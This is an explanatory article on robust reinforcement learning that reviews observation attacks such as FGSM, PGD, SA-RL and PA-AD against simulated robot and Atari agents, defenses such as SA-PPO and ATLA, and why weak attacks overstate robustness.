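# What robust reinforcement learning defenses cost and how well they withstand stronger attacks

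## What robust reinforcement learning defenses promise and how they are tested

Robust reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents, programs that make a series of decisions, to keep performing well when something interferes with them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. It usually learns in a simulator whose conditions stay fixed, but after deployment a sensor may be noisy, a floor may be slippery, or someone may deliberately tamper with the agent's inputs. Robust methods prepare for this by assuming an adversary, nearly always another algorithm, that disturbs the agent within set limits to lower its reward.

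Assuming an adversary is useful even where none exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. A deliberate search for failures can find the same flaw.

A defense is a training method meant to preserve an agent's reward under such interference. Its value depends on how much reward the agent loses when nobody interferes and how much of the protection remains under a stronger attack, especially one trained or tuned against that particular agent.

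### Reward, return and value

The agent's task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$, and the agent takes action $a_t$ and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state according to the transition probabilities, which depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$ so that later rewards count for less. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$.

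*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a gridworld as an example, in which an agent moves from cell to cell. Reaching the target earns +1 and ends the game, each encounter with a trap earns −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under a policy that heads straight for the target, a cell next to the target has value 1, a cell two moves away has 0.9, and a cell three moves away has 0.81. Each value equals the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next cell, which is the simplest case of the Bellman equation.

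If an adversary shifts the agent's reading of its own position by one cell in any direction, the agent takes the best action for the wrong cell. Zhang and colleagues computed an adversary that repeatedly leads the agent into a trap, so that its undiscounted total reward falls without limit. The agent looks up its actions in a table, so the failure can't come from a neural network misreading an image. The weakness is in the policy itself, which is optimal only when the readings are true.

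Experimenters mostly train agents on the discounted sum of rewards and report the undiscounted total over an episode, or one run of the task. The total an agent earns when nobody interferes is its nominal return, which papers also call clean or natural return.

### Three things an adversary can change

A threat model specifies what the adversary may change, by how much and how often, and what it knows about the agent. In reinforcement learning, the adversary usually targets the agent's observations, the agent's actions or the dynamics of the environment.

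The usual framework for attacks on observations is the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The adversary changes the state the agent observes but not the true state. In the paper's example, a car with a faulty GPS reading steers as though it were elsewhere and may hit a wall.

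An adversary that targets actions interferes after the agent has decided. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) defines two forms of this attack, in which the adversary either mixes a disturbance into the chosen action or sometimes replaces it. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) specifies that, in the replacement form, the adversary takes control with at most a fixed probability and then performs the worst possible action.

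In a robust Markov decision process, the agent observes the true state, but the environment follows the least favorable transition probabilities from a permitted set. This covers changes in the dynamics, such as changes in mass or friction. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) shows two ways to test robustness to them, either by varying mass and friction over a range or by freezing the trained agent and training a new adversary against it. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) rates attacks on the dynamics as potentially the most realistic of the three.

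A false observation changes the future only if it changes the agent's decision, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, while a single altered transition affects everything that follows. A defense against false observations may therefore not help when the environment itself changes, such as when a floor becomes slippery. Most of the experimental literature concerns observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) also focuses on them, citing the many earlier studies that did the same.

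### The max-min objective and the attack budget

In an SA-MDP the adversary is a function $\nu$ that turns the true state $s$ into a reported state $\nu(s)$. The defender wants the policy that does best against the most harmful adversary:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu:\ \nu(s)\in B_\epsilon(s)}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t))$$

For a fixed policy, the inner minimum is the worst-case return over all permitted adversaries. The outer maximum is taken over policies, so the solution is the policy with the highest worst-case return. The policy chooses its action based on the false reading, but rewards and transitions still depend on the true state.

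The set $B_\epsilon(s)$ contains every reading that the adversary may substitute for $s$. Most studies define it as an $\ell_\infty$ ball:

$$B_\epsilon(s)=\{x:\ \lVert x-s\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon\}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a vector is the size of its largest coordinate, so this limit lets the adversary change every coordinate at once by up to $\epsilon$, the attack budget. The adversary may choose a new perturbation at every step. For Atari games, where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, Zhang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ in 2020 to 1/255, one level on the usual 256-level scale. For simulated walking robots, they used 0.05 to 0.2 on normalized coordinates, depending on the robot. Other papers use different values.

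Robust reinforcement learning is useful only if the range of environments the policy must handle is limited. Schott and colleagues observe that a policy that must cope with every conceivable environment ends up giving every action equal probability in every state.

The inner minimum can be computed exactly for a fixed policy in a small, finite problem. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that a modified Bellman equation, in which the adversary picks the most harmful permitted reading at each state, converges to the exact worst-case value. This is feasible for a gridworld, but problems with Atari screens or continuous joint angles are too large, so experimenters must use a search that may miss the exact minimum.

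### Agents and test beds

The experiments repeatedly use two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the deep Q-network (DQN). PPO adjusts the policy directly toward actions that turned out better than expected, while discouraging large changes in any single update. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the return from each available action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that methods that learn action values generally suit tasks with a short list of discrete actions, while methods that learn the policy directly handle continuous actions. The experiments therefore use DQN mostly on Atari games and PPO mostly on robots.

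The robots are simulated in a physics engine called MuJoCo. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah has a flat body with a front and a back leg, and Ant has four legs. The agent receives positions, angles and velocities, sets the force at each joint, and earns reward mainly for moving forward. A competent walker earns several thousand points in an episode. In the Atari games, the agent receives recent screen images and its reward is the game's score, which in Pong ranges from −21 to +21.

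### How gradient attacks work

A neural network's gradient with respect to its input shows how a small change in each coordinate would alter the output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced for image classifiers, computes that gradient once and shifts every coordinate by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

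Here $J$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $y$ is the right answer. A game has no label for the right move, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, treated the agent's preferred action as the right answer and perturbed the screen to make the agent prefer it less. They attacked agents trained with three learning algorithms on four Atari games. In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more, even though the altered image was identical to the original once stored in ordinary 8-bit form.

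Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the operation in smaller steps. After each step it recomputes the gradient, and if the input has left the permitted set, it moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that PGD runs against image classifiers reached similar losses from many random starting points, and argued from this that PGD is about the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2020), an undefended DQN that won every point of Pong when not attacked lost every point under ten PGD steps with a budget of 1/255.

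Both methods choose each perturbation separately, without planning ahead, a limitation that does not arise with single images. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such attacks myopic because they keep the agent from its best action now, whereas the strongest adversary might allow good actions for a while to steer the agent toward a trap. A learned adversary, trained by reinforcement learning against one fixed agent, can discover such plans.

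### Two families of defense

Regularization-based defenses add a robustness penalty to the ordinary training loss, so that the agent minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}$$

The best-known case is SA-PPO, which adds to PPO a penalty on how much the action probabilities can change when the observation moves within the budget. Some papers call this penalty SA-Reg. It is meant to make the policy smooth, so that a false observation leads to nearly the same action as the true one and does little harm.

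A theorem gives a reason for the penalty but not a usable guarantee. It states that the gap between nominal and worst-case return is at most a constant times the distance between the agent's action probabilities on true and on perturbed readings. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant in the original 2020 version to $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. At a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting, that is 20,000 times the largest single-step reward, while the discounted return cannot exceed 100 times that reward. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below about 0.01.

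The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between reward and robustness, and Andam and colleagues count it among the most important settings in robust training. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent trains as usual. An agent that ignored its observations and always acted the same way would incur no penalty but be useless at most tasks.

Attack-driven defenses train the agent on trajectories that an adversary perturbs, without changing the loss. The adversary may be a gradient attack or a second agent that trains in alternation with the first, which requires extra trajectories. Perturbations compound along a trajectory, so an attack of constant strength tends to be either too destructive to learn from or too mild to be useful, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper proposes adjusting the strength state by state.

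### What a measured return can show

Nominal return is easy to estimate by averaging the agent's return over many undisturbed runs. Whether a loss of nominal return is acceptable depends on the application. Carlini and colleagues argue that any loss may be too much where attacks are unlikely and errors under attack do little harm. Not every defense causes a loss, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* reports that its robust training improved performance even without perturbations.

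Experimenters can measure attacked return, which is the return under a particular attack or the lowest over the attacks they tried, but they cannot measure worst-case return. Because the worst case is the minimum expected return over all permitted adversaries, attacked return can fall below it only through sampling error. Attacked return is therefore an upper estimate of worst-case return, and a weak attack makes that estimate too high. Only a proof can provide a lower limit, called a certified bound, which is a return below which no attack within the budget can push the agent.

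Weak attacks can make an agent look much more robust than it is. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested an undefended PPO agent on Walker2d at an attack budget of 0.05. Its nominal return was about 4,620. Random noise reduced this to 4,480, an attack guided by the agent's own value network to 4,589, and an attack that pushes the agent's actions as far as possible from their normal values to 4,469. Even under the most damaging of these three, the agent kept about 97% of its return. A fourth attack first learned its own estimate of how good each action was for this fixed agent, then followed that estimate's gradient. It reduced the return to 914, about 20% of the nominal value.

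An attack can also fail for a technical reason. A DQN always takes its top-rated action, and a tiny change in the image rarely alters which action that is, so the gradient FGSM needs is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by converting the network's ratings into smooth probabilities when computing the attack. A tester who applied FGSM unchanged would have found no harmful direction and might have called the agent robust.

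For this reason, Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or tunes against the specific defense with full knowledge of how it works. The default settings of standard attacks were chosen for older defenses and may suit a new one badly. Running the same attack on a defended and an undefended agent does not solve the problem, because the attack may fit one agent better than the other, and the difference can then be mistaken for robustness. This happens with trained attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) found that the training settings that produced the strongest attackers of one defense often produced weak attackers of another.

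## Smoothness-trained agents against learned adversaries, 2020 to 2022

Researchers typically defended image classifiers by attacking the model during training and having it learn from the altered images. The same method worked badly when applied to an agent's observations. A smoothness penalty replaced it, and agents trained with that penalty were soon tested against attackers that were also trained.

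### Training on attacked observations

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents while an attack altered their observations on half or all of the training steps. On Hopper, with an attack budget of 0.075, an ordinary PPO agent earned a nominal return of about 3,168, while the agent attacked on half its steps earned 174 and the agent attacked on every step earned 6. Neither attacked agent had learned to hop. Under the most damaging of five attacks for each agent, their returns fell to 42 and 4, and the ordinary agent's fell to 734. Training under attack on half and all of the steps also reduced the nominal return on Walker2d from 4,620 to −11 and −113, and on Humanoid, a two-legged body with 376 observation coordinates, from 5,271 to 234 and 141.

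Training on attacked frames did little for Atari agents either. Behzadan and Munir used it in 2017 to raise a DQN's attacked score in Pong from −21 to −5, still a clear loss. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN with attacks on half its frames, and it lost every point of Pong under ten steps of PGD, just as an undefended DQN did. In BankHeist it scored 9 under attack, while the undefended agent scored 56.

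A likely reason for the collapse is that an agent collects its own training data. A robot that falls over at once never collects data on walking, whereas a classifier under attack still trains on the same labeled pictures. The collapse was not inevitable, since in 2021 Zhang and colleagues again trained a Hopper agent against an attack guided by a value estimate, at the same budget, and it reached a nominal return of 2,755.

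### From lost return to a penalty

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative based on a limit on how much an attack can reduce the agent's return. An attack on observations has the same effect as replacing the agent's policy with one that, in state $s$, does whatever the original would do on seeing the false reading $\nu(s)$. The damage is therefore the difference in value between the two policies, and a 2017 theorem by Joshua Achiam and colleagues limits that difference when the policies choose similar actions.

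The measure of similarity is the total variation distance, which is half the summed difference between two sets of action probabilities:

$$D_{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance that any permitted false reading can cause in any state, and let $R_{\max}$ be the size of the largest single-step reward. The attack then costs return in two ways. In the states the agent would have visited anyway, wrong actions cost at most $2R_{\max}\delta$ per step, or $2R_{\max}\delta/(1-\gamma)$ over the whole discounted future. Wrong actions also take the agent to different states with different rewards, which costs at most $2\gamma R_{\max}\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. Under the most harmful adversary $\nu^*$, the total loss satisfies

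$$V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\pi}_{\nu^*}(s)\ \le\ 2R_{\max}\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\delta\ =\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta$$

This form corrects the 2020 proof, which dropped the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the first of the two terms. At a discount factor of 0.99, the correction changes the constant by only 1%, and it does not affect the argument for the penalty. Andam and colleagues also proved a version that uses the average distance over the states the agent visits instead of the maximum over all states. The average is closer to what the training code computes.

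Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for continuous actions, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. A standard inequality connects the two:

$$D_{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}}$$

A PPO agent for a robot usually draws its action from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. The network outputs the mean action $\mu(s)$, and the spread $\Sigma$ is the same in every state. The KL divergence between two such distributions depends only on how far apart their means are, and the penalty becomes

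$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\ \max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

The penalty adds up, over the states in the training batch, the squared distance that the worst false reading can move the mean action, measured against the policy's own random variation. If that reading shifts one coordinate of the action by a fifth of a standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the total variation distance is at most 0.1. Lowering that maximum to 0.01, roughly where the bound starts to be informative, would require a shift of at most a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

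A DQN needs a different penalty because it always takes its top-rated action, which makes the total variation distance 0 if a false reading leaves that action on top and 1 otherwise. The DQN version, SA-DQN, penalizes the network when a permitted false reading brings another action's rating close to or above that of the original top action. Against a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255, an SA-DQN agent still won every point of Pong and scored 1,232 in BankHeist.

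### Two ways to find the worst reading

The penalty contains a maximum over false readings, so every training update has to solve a small attack problem by finding the false reading that changes the agent's action most. Ordinary gradient ascent cannot start from the true reading, because the distance between the agent's actions on the true and false readings is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero.

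One solution is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each gradient step and so moves the search off its starting point. Zhang and colleagues found that ten steps were enough. The search can still stop at a reading that is not the worst one and so underestimate the maximum. An agent can then do well on the underestimate but remain vulnerable to readings the search missed.

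Convex relaxation bounds the maximum without searching for it. It replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simple limits that enclose every possible output of the unit, then carries those limits through the layers. This gives an upper bound on the true maximum, so training the network to lower the bound also limits the maximum. The variant that Zhang and colleagues used takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network. This is practical for robots because their policy networks are small and most of the training time goes into simulating the physics.

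Both solvers produced agents that earned much higher returns under attack than ordinary PPO agents, and about the same or better returns without an attack. Under the most damaging of the five attacks, the SGLD agents earned 1,403 on Hopper, 2,468 on Walker2d and 6,074 on Humanoid, where the ordinary agents earned 734, 914 and 884. The convex-relaxation agents earned 1,224, 2,076 and 4,690. SGLD, which provides no guarantee, therefore did better than convex relaxation on all three tasks, though these are single agents and their returns varied a good deal from episode to episode. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per task, most SA-PPO agents kept more return under attack than most ordinary ones.

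They applied the same idea to DDPG, an algorithm that learns a single action for each state instead of a distribution over actions. They trained 11 agents per method and reported the one with the median return under attack. On Ant, at a budget of 0.2, the undefended agent scored 142 under attack and the SGLD-trained agent scored 2,007. In a pole-balancing task with a top score of 1,000, the undefended agent scored 92 under attack, the SGLD agent 423 and the convex-relaxation agent 1,000, though convex relaxation was not better on every task.

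### Attacks that follow a gradient

How much these numbers mean depends on the attacks. The critic attack, which Pattanaik and colleagues proposed in 2018, relies on an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It changes the false reading $\hat s$ in small steps, staying within the budget, so that the agent's response has the lowest possible value in the true state:

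$$\hat s \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{B_\epsilon(s)}\big[\hat s-\eta\,\nabla_{\hat s}\,Q(s,\pi(\hat s))\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the projection is the same as in PGD. PPO learns no such function, only $V(s)$, the value of being in a state, so Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to look for a reading with a low $V(\hat s)$. The agent then sees a situation it rates as bad, but the right response to that situation may also be a good one in its real situation, which is why this attack barely hurt the undefended Walker2d agent. The failed adversarial training of 2020 used the same weak attack.

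The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no value estimate. It searches for the reading that moves the agent's action distribution furthest from normal, as measured by KL divergence. MAD is a poor test of SA-PPO because SA-PPO is trained to keep this divergence small, and because an unusual action is not always harmful. On Hopper, the convex-relaxation agent scored 3,443 points under MAD but 1,236 under an attack that targeted its return.

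That more damaging attack was Robust Sarsa. The attacker runs the fixed agent and fits its own $Q$ function to the recorded steps, adjusting each estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. An extra term in the loss penalizes estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly, because the gradient of such an estimate is misleading. The attacker then uses the fitted function in the critic formula.

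The extra term can make the attack much stronger. On the undefended Hopper agent, the attack reduced the return to 2,757 without the term and to 779 with it. The SGLD-trained SA-PPO agent earned 3,643 without the term, slightly more than its nominal return, and 1,403 with it. A tester who left the term out would have concluded that the defense was complete. The term does not always help the attacker, though. The undefended Humanoid agent's return fell to 716 without it and only to 1,036 with it.

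Robust Sarsa only partly accounts for later rewards. It learns its $Q$ function from undisturbed runs, so it estimates the effect of each false reading as if the agent would see the true state from the next step on. An attacker that plans for a series of false readings can reduce the agent's reward further.

### Attacking as a learning problem

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the most harmful adversary for a fixed agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker sees the true state $s$, and its action is the reading $\hat s$ that it shows the agent. From the attacker's side, the agent's response is just part of how the environment behaves:

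$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \hat r=-r$$

The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, with a large penalty for altering an observation by more than the budget allows. For a fixed agent, the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, and the policy that solves it is the worst possible adversary for that agent. Standard theory guarantees that such an adversary exists and can be deterministic. The defender has no such guarantee, because there may be no policy that is best in every state under attack.

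In the gridworld, the attacker earns +1 each time the agent enters a trap and −1 when the agent reaches the target. A false reading that sends the agent one cell off course may do no harm at that step, but the attacker's value function still credits it for the trap the agent enters a few moves later.

On the robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train a neural network as the attacker. The network outputs a change to the observation, which the program clips to the budget. It learns by trial and error over many episodes, so it must be able to run the agent, but it needs no access to the agent's weights or gradients. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. Zhang and colleagues put the word "optimal" in quotation marks because training a neural network does not guarantee the best solution. To compensate, they trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings for each agent and kept the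 most damaging. That was thorough for 2021, though Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 attackers against each agent in their 2026 re-test.

### What the learned adversary did in 2021

The table gives the average return over 50 episodes, with "learned" standing for the SA-RL adversary.

| Task (budget) | Undefended, nominal | Undefended, Robust Sarsa | Undefended, learned | SA-PPO, Robust Sarsa | SA-PPO, learned |
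|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The Robust Sarsa attack left the undefended Ant and HalfCheetah agents barely moving. The learned adversary made them run backward, which made their returns negative.

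SA-PPO also lost return on every task, including about 900 points each on Walker2d and Ant. Its advantage over the undefended agent narrowed only on Walker2d, from 2,472 points to 1,822. On the other three tasks the advantage widened, because the stronger attack reduced the undefended agent's return even more. Smoothness training therefore did protect the agent, although on HalfCheetah SA-PPO's nominal return was only about half that of the undefended agent.

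Adversarial training against the critic attack fared much worse. Under Robust Sarsa, it appeared to help on all four tasks. On Hopper, the trained agent scored 1,219 and the undefended agent 794, a gain of about 50%. Under the learned adversary, the trained Hopper agent scored 291 and the undefended one 636. The order also reversed on Walker2d, where the trained agent's return fell from 1,713 to 733, below the undefended agent's 1,086, though both returns varied widely between episodes. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the trained agents still did somewhat better than the undefended ones. Testing with Robust Sarsa alone would have missed that the trained Hopper agent was easier to break than the undefended one.

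These numbers come from one agent per method and task. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each combination, ranked them by their lowest return under random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, and tested only the median agent against the learned adversary. Choosing the median guards against reporting a lucky run, but the results don't show how the other 20 agents would have fared against this strongest attack.

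### Alternating training and the use of memory

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that smoothing a network does not by itself repair a weak policy. A smooth gridworld policy would make the same move in neighboring cells, so the agent could not steer around traps. The agent needs a policy that accounts for possible false readings.

The proposed defense was alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It freezes the adversary and updates the agent on trajectories with false readings, then freezes the agent and updates the adversary, and repeats. Earlier adversarial training used a fixed attack method, whereas ATLA's adversary is repeatedly retrained to exploit the agent's current weaknesses.

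An agent under attack also has a reason to use memory. Several true states can produce the same false reading, so the agent can no longer identify its state from a single reading. Earlier readings and actions narrow the possibilities. For example, an agent that knows roughly where it was and which way it moved can discount a reading that doesn't fit. Formally, an agent facing a fixed adversary is in a partially observable Markov decision process, a type of problem whose best solutions generally depend on past observations and actions.

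In the gridworld, a solver built for such problems found a controller with eight internal memory states that earned nearly the full reward despite the adversary. The adversary stayed fixed in that test, so a new one trained against the controller might still succeed. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries a summary of past readings from step to step.

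They tested each agent with six attacks: random noise, the critic attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa, the learned adversary and Snooping, which runs MAD on an imitation of the agent and passes the resulting readings to the real agent. The table shows each agent's lowest return across the six.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
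| PPO with LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| Critic-based adversarial training | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory gave little protection to an agent that had never trained under attack. Adding memory to ATLA helped on every task, but not enough on Ant, where observations have 111 coordinates and most of the improvement came from the smoothness penalty. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but their results show SA-PPO ahead on all four tasks. Combining ATLA, memory and the smoothness penalty gave the best results on all four.

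On Hopper, increasing the smoothness penalty did not bring SA-PPO up to the level of the combined agent at any weight tested, and at the largest weight SA-PPO's nominal return dropped to 1,436. ATLA trained for 5 million steps and PPO for 2 million on every task except Ant, where both trained for 10 million. According to Zhang and colleagues, longer training makes no difference to an ordinary PPO agent under strong attack, so the extra training probably does not explain the gain.

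An ATLA agent's measured robustness could also depend on when training stopped. The combined Hopper agent received a reward of 3,181 under the Robust Sarsa attack after 80% of its training, but 2,244 at the end.

Even in these experiments, Robust Sarsa did more damage than the learned adversary to 5 of the 28 agents. The combined Walker2d agent, for instance, averaged 3,239 under Robust Sarsa and 3,663 under the learned adversary. An optimal adversary would do at least as much damage as any other attack with the same budget, so at least some of the learned adversaries were not optimal.

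### Searching over actions instead of observations

Sun and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the number of values the attacker must choose. An SA-RL attacker has to learn a change to every coordinate of the observation, which means 111 numbers per step on Ant and thousands of pixels in an Atari game. But a false observation matters only through the action it causes, and an action involves far fewer choices. An Atari agent picks from at most 18 actions, and an Ant agent sets eight joint forces.

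Their attack, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), divides the work accordingly. A "director," trained by reinforcement learning with the negated reward, decides which action $\hat a$ it wants from the agent. An "actor," which is a gradient search and learns nothing, then looks for the permitted reading that brings the agent closest to that action:

$$\hat s=\arg\min_{x\in B_\epsilon(s)}\ \lVert \pi(x)-\hat a\rVert$$

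The director can therefore plan several steps ahead without learning how to fool the network. This form applies to continuous actions, whereas against a DQN the actor tries to raise the desired action's Q-value above all the others.

Sun and colleagues proved that, for finite problems, restricting the search in this way does not exclude the best attack. Among the most harmful attacks, there is always one that pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director only has to find the right direction in each state. The proof assumes that both parts solve their problems perfectly, which neither does in practice. PA-AD also needs the agent's weights to compute gradients, while SA-RL can treat the agent as a black box.

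PA-AD's advantage over SA-RL was greatest on images. With a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level, PA-AD made an undefended DQN lose every point of Pong, while an SA-RL attacker trained for the same number of steps left its score at 20 out of 21. In RoadRunner, at a budget of 0.0005, PA-AD cut the score from about 46,000 to zero, and SA-RL cut it to about 44,000. Among the undefended robots, PA-AD lowered Ant's score to −2,580 (−872 under SA-RL), Hopper's to 160 (636) and Walker2d's to 804 (1,086). SA-RL was stronger only on HalfCheetah, where it lowered the score to −660 and PA-AD lowered it to −356.

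Sun and colleagues then attacked SA-PPO and the strongest ATLA agents, which had both memory and the smoothness penalty. They also trained their own agents with PA-ATLA, which is the ATLA procedure with a PA-AD attacker.

| Task | SA-PPO, SA-RL | SA-PPO, PA-AD | ATLA, SA-RL | ATLA, PA-AD | PA-ATLA, SA-RL | PA-ATLA, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
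| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

On Ant, the ATLA agent kept about 70% of its nominal return under SA-RL, the learned adversary of 2021, but only 4% under PA-AD at the same budget. The SA-PPO agent ran backward under PA-AD. On Walker2d, SA-PPO's lead over an undefended agent fell from more than 1,800 points under SA-RL to 238 under PA-AD. The defenses held up best on HalfCheetah, where SA-PPO lost only about 500 points. Both defenses still beat the undefended agent under PA-AD on every task, but on Ant and Walker2d they lost most of the return they had seemed to protect.

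PA-ATLA was the most robust of the three, though by how much depends on the measure. Sun and colleagues ranked agents by their average return across five attacks, including random noise. The ATLA agent on Ant averages 3,745, although one of the five attacks reduces its return to 220. A real attacker would use the most damaging attack, so the lowest return is a better measure of robustness. PA-ATLA also leads on all four tasks by that measure, but its margin over ATLA on Hopper is 297 points, compared with 1,289 under PA-AD alone. The margin shrinks because SA-RL, an older attack, did more damage to the PA-ATLA agent than PA-AD, which it had trained against. PA-ATLA's figures come from its developers' own first round of attacks, as did SA-PPO's in 2020 and ATLA's in 2021, before a newer attack lowered both.

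## Six defenses against 2,328 trained attackers each

The rule that a tester should build the attack around the defense comes from image classification. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference. Seven worked mainly by making the classifier's gradients useless, for example through a random or non-differentiable step. Standard gradient attacks failed against these defenses, but the classifiers were still easy to fool. The paper's attacks averaged over the randomness, replaced the non-differentiable steps with smooth approximations, and broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly.

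In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen newer defenses, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Developers who defend agents do not always follow the rule. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) protects a simulated driver with three filters. One adds random noise to the observation, one rebuilds it from patterns learned on undisturbed data, and one keeps only its main statistical components. A DQN then acts on the average of the three outputs. In a highway scenario, the FGSM attack cut the average reward from 30.6 to 5.9, and the filters raised it to 18.4. In a merging scenario, they raised it from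 2.9 to 11.5, close to the 11.9 the driver earned without an attack. But the attack computed its gradient on the DQN alone. An attacker who knew about the filters could compute the gradient through the filters and the network together, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness.

### When the attacker must be trained

When testers attack a classifier, they can see immediately whether the label changed. They can run many attacks on the same image and count it as broken if any succeeds. An agent's losses, however, build up over hundreds of steps, so the strongest attacks have to learn from whole episodes, and that learning can fail. A high return under attack can therefore mean either that the agent is robust or that the attacker was badly trained.

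In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published two evaluations that deal with this problem by training attackers with a wide range of settings. The first introduced their defense, Advis, and compared it with SA-PPO, ATLA, PA-ATLA and two other defenses, RADIAL and WocaR-RL. The second tested RADIAL and WocaR-RL with the SA-Reg penalty added.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

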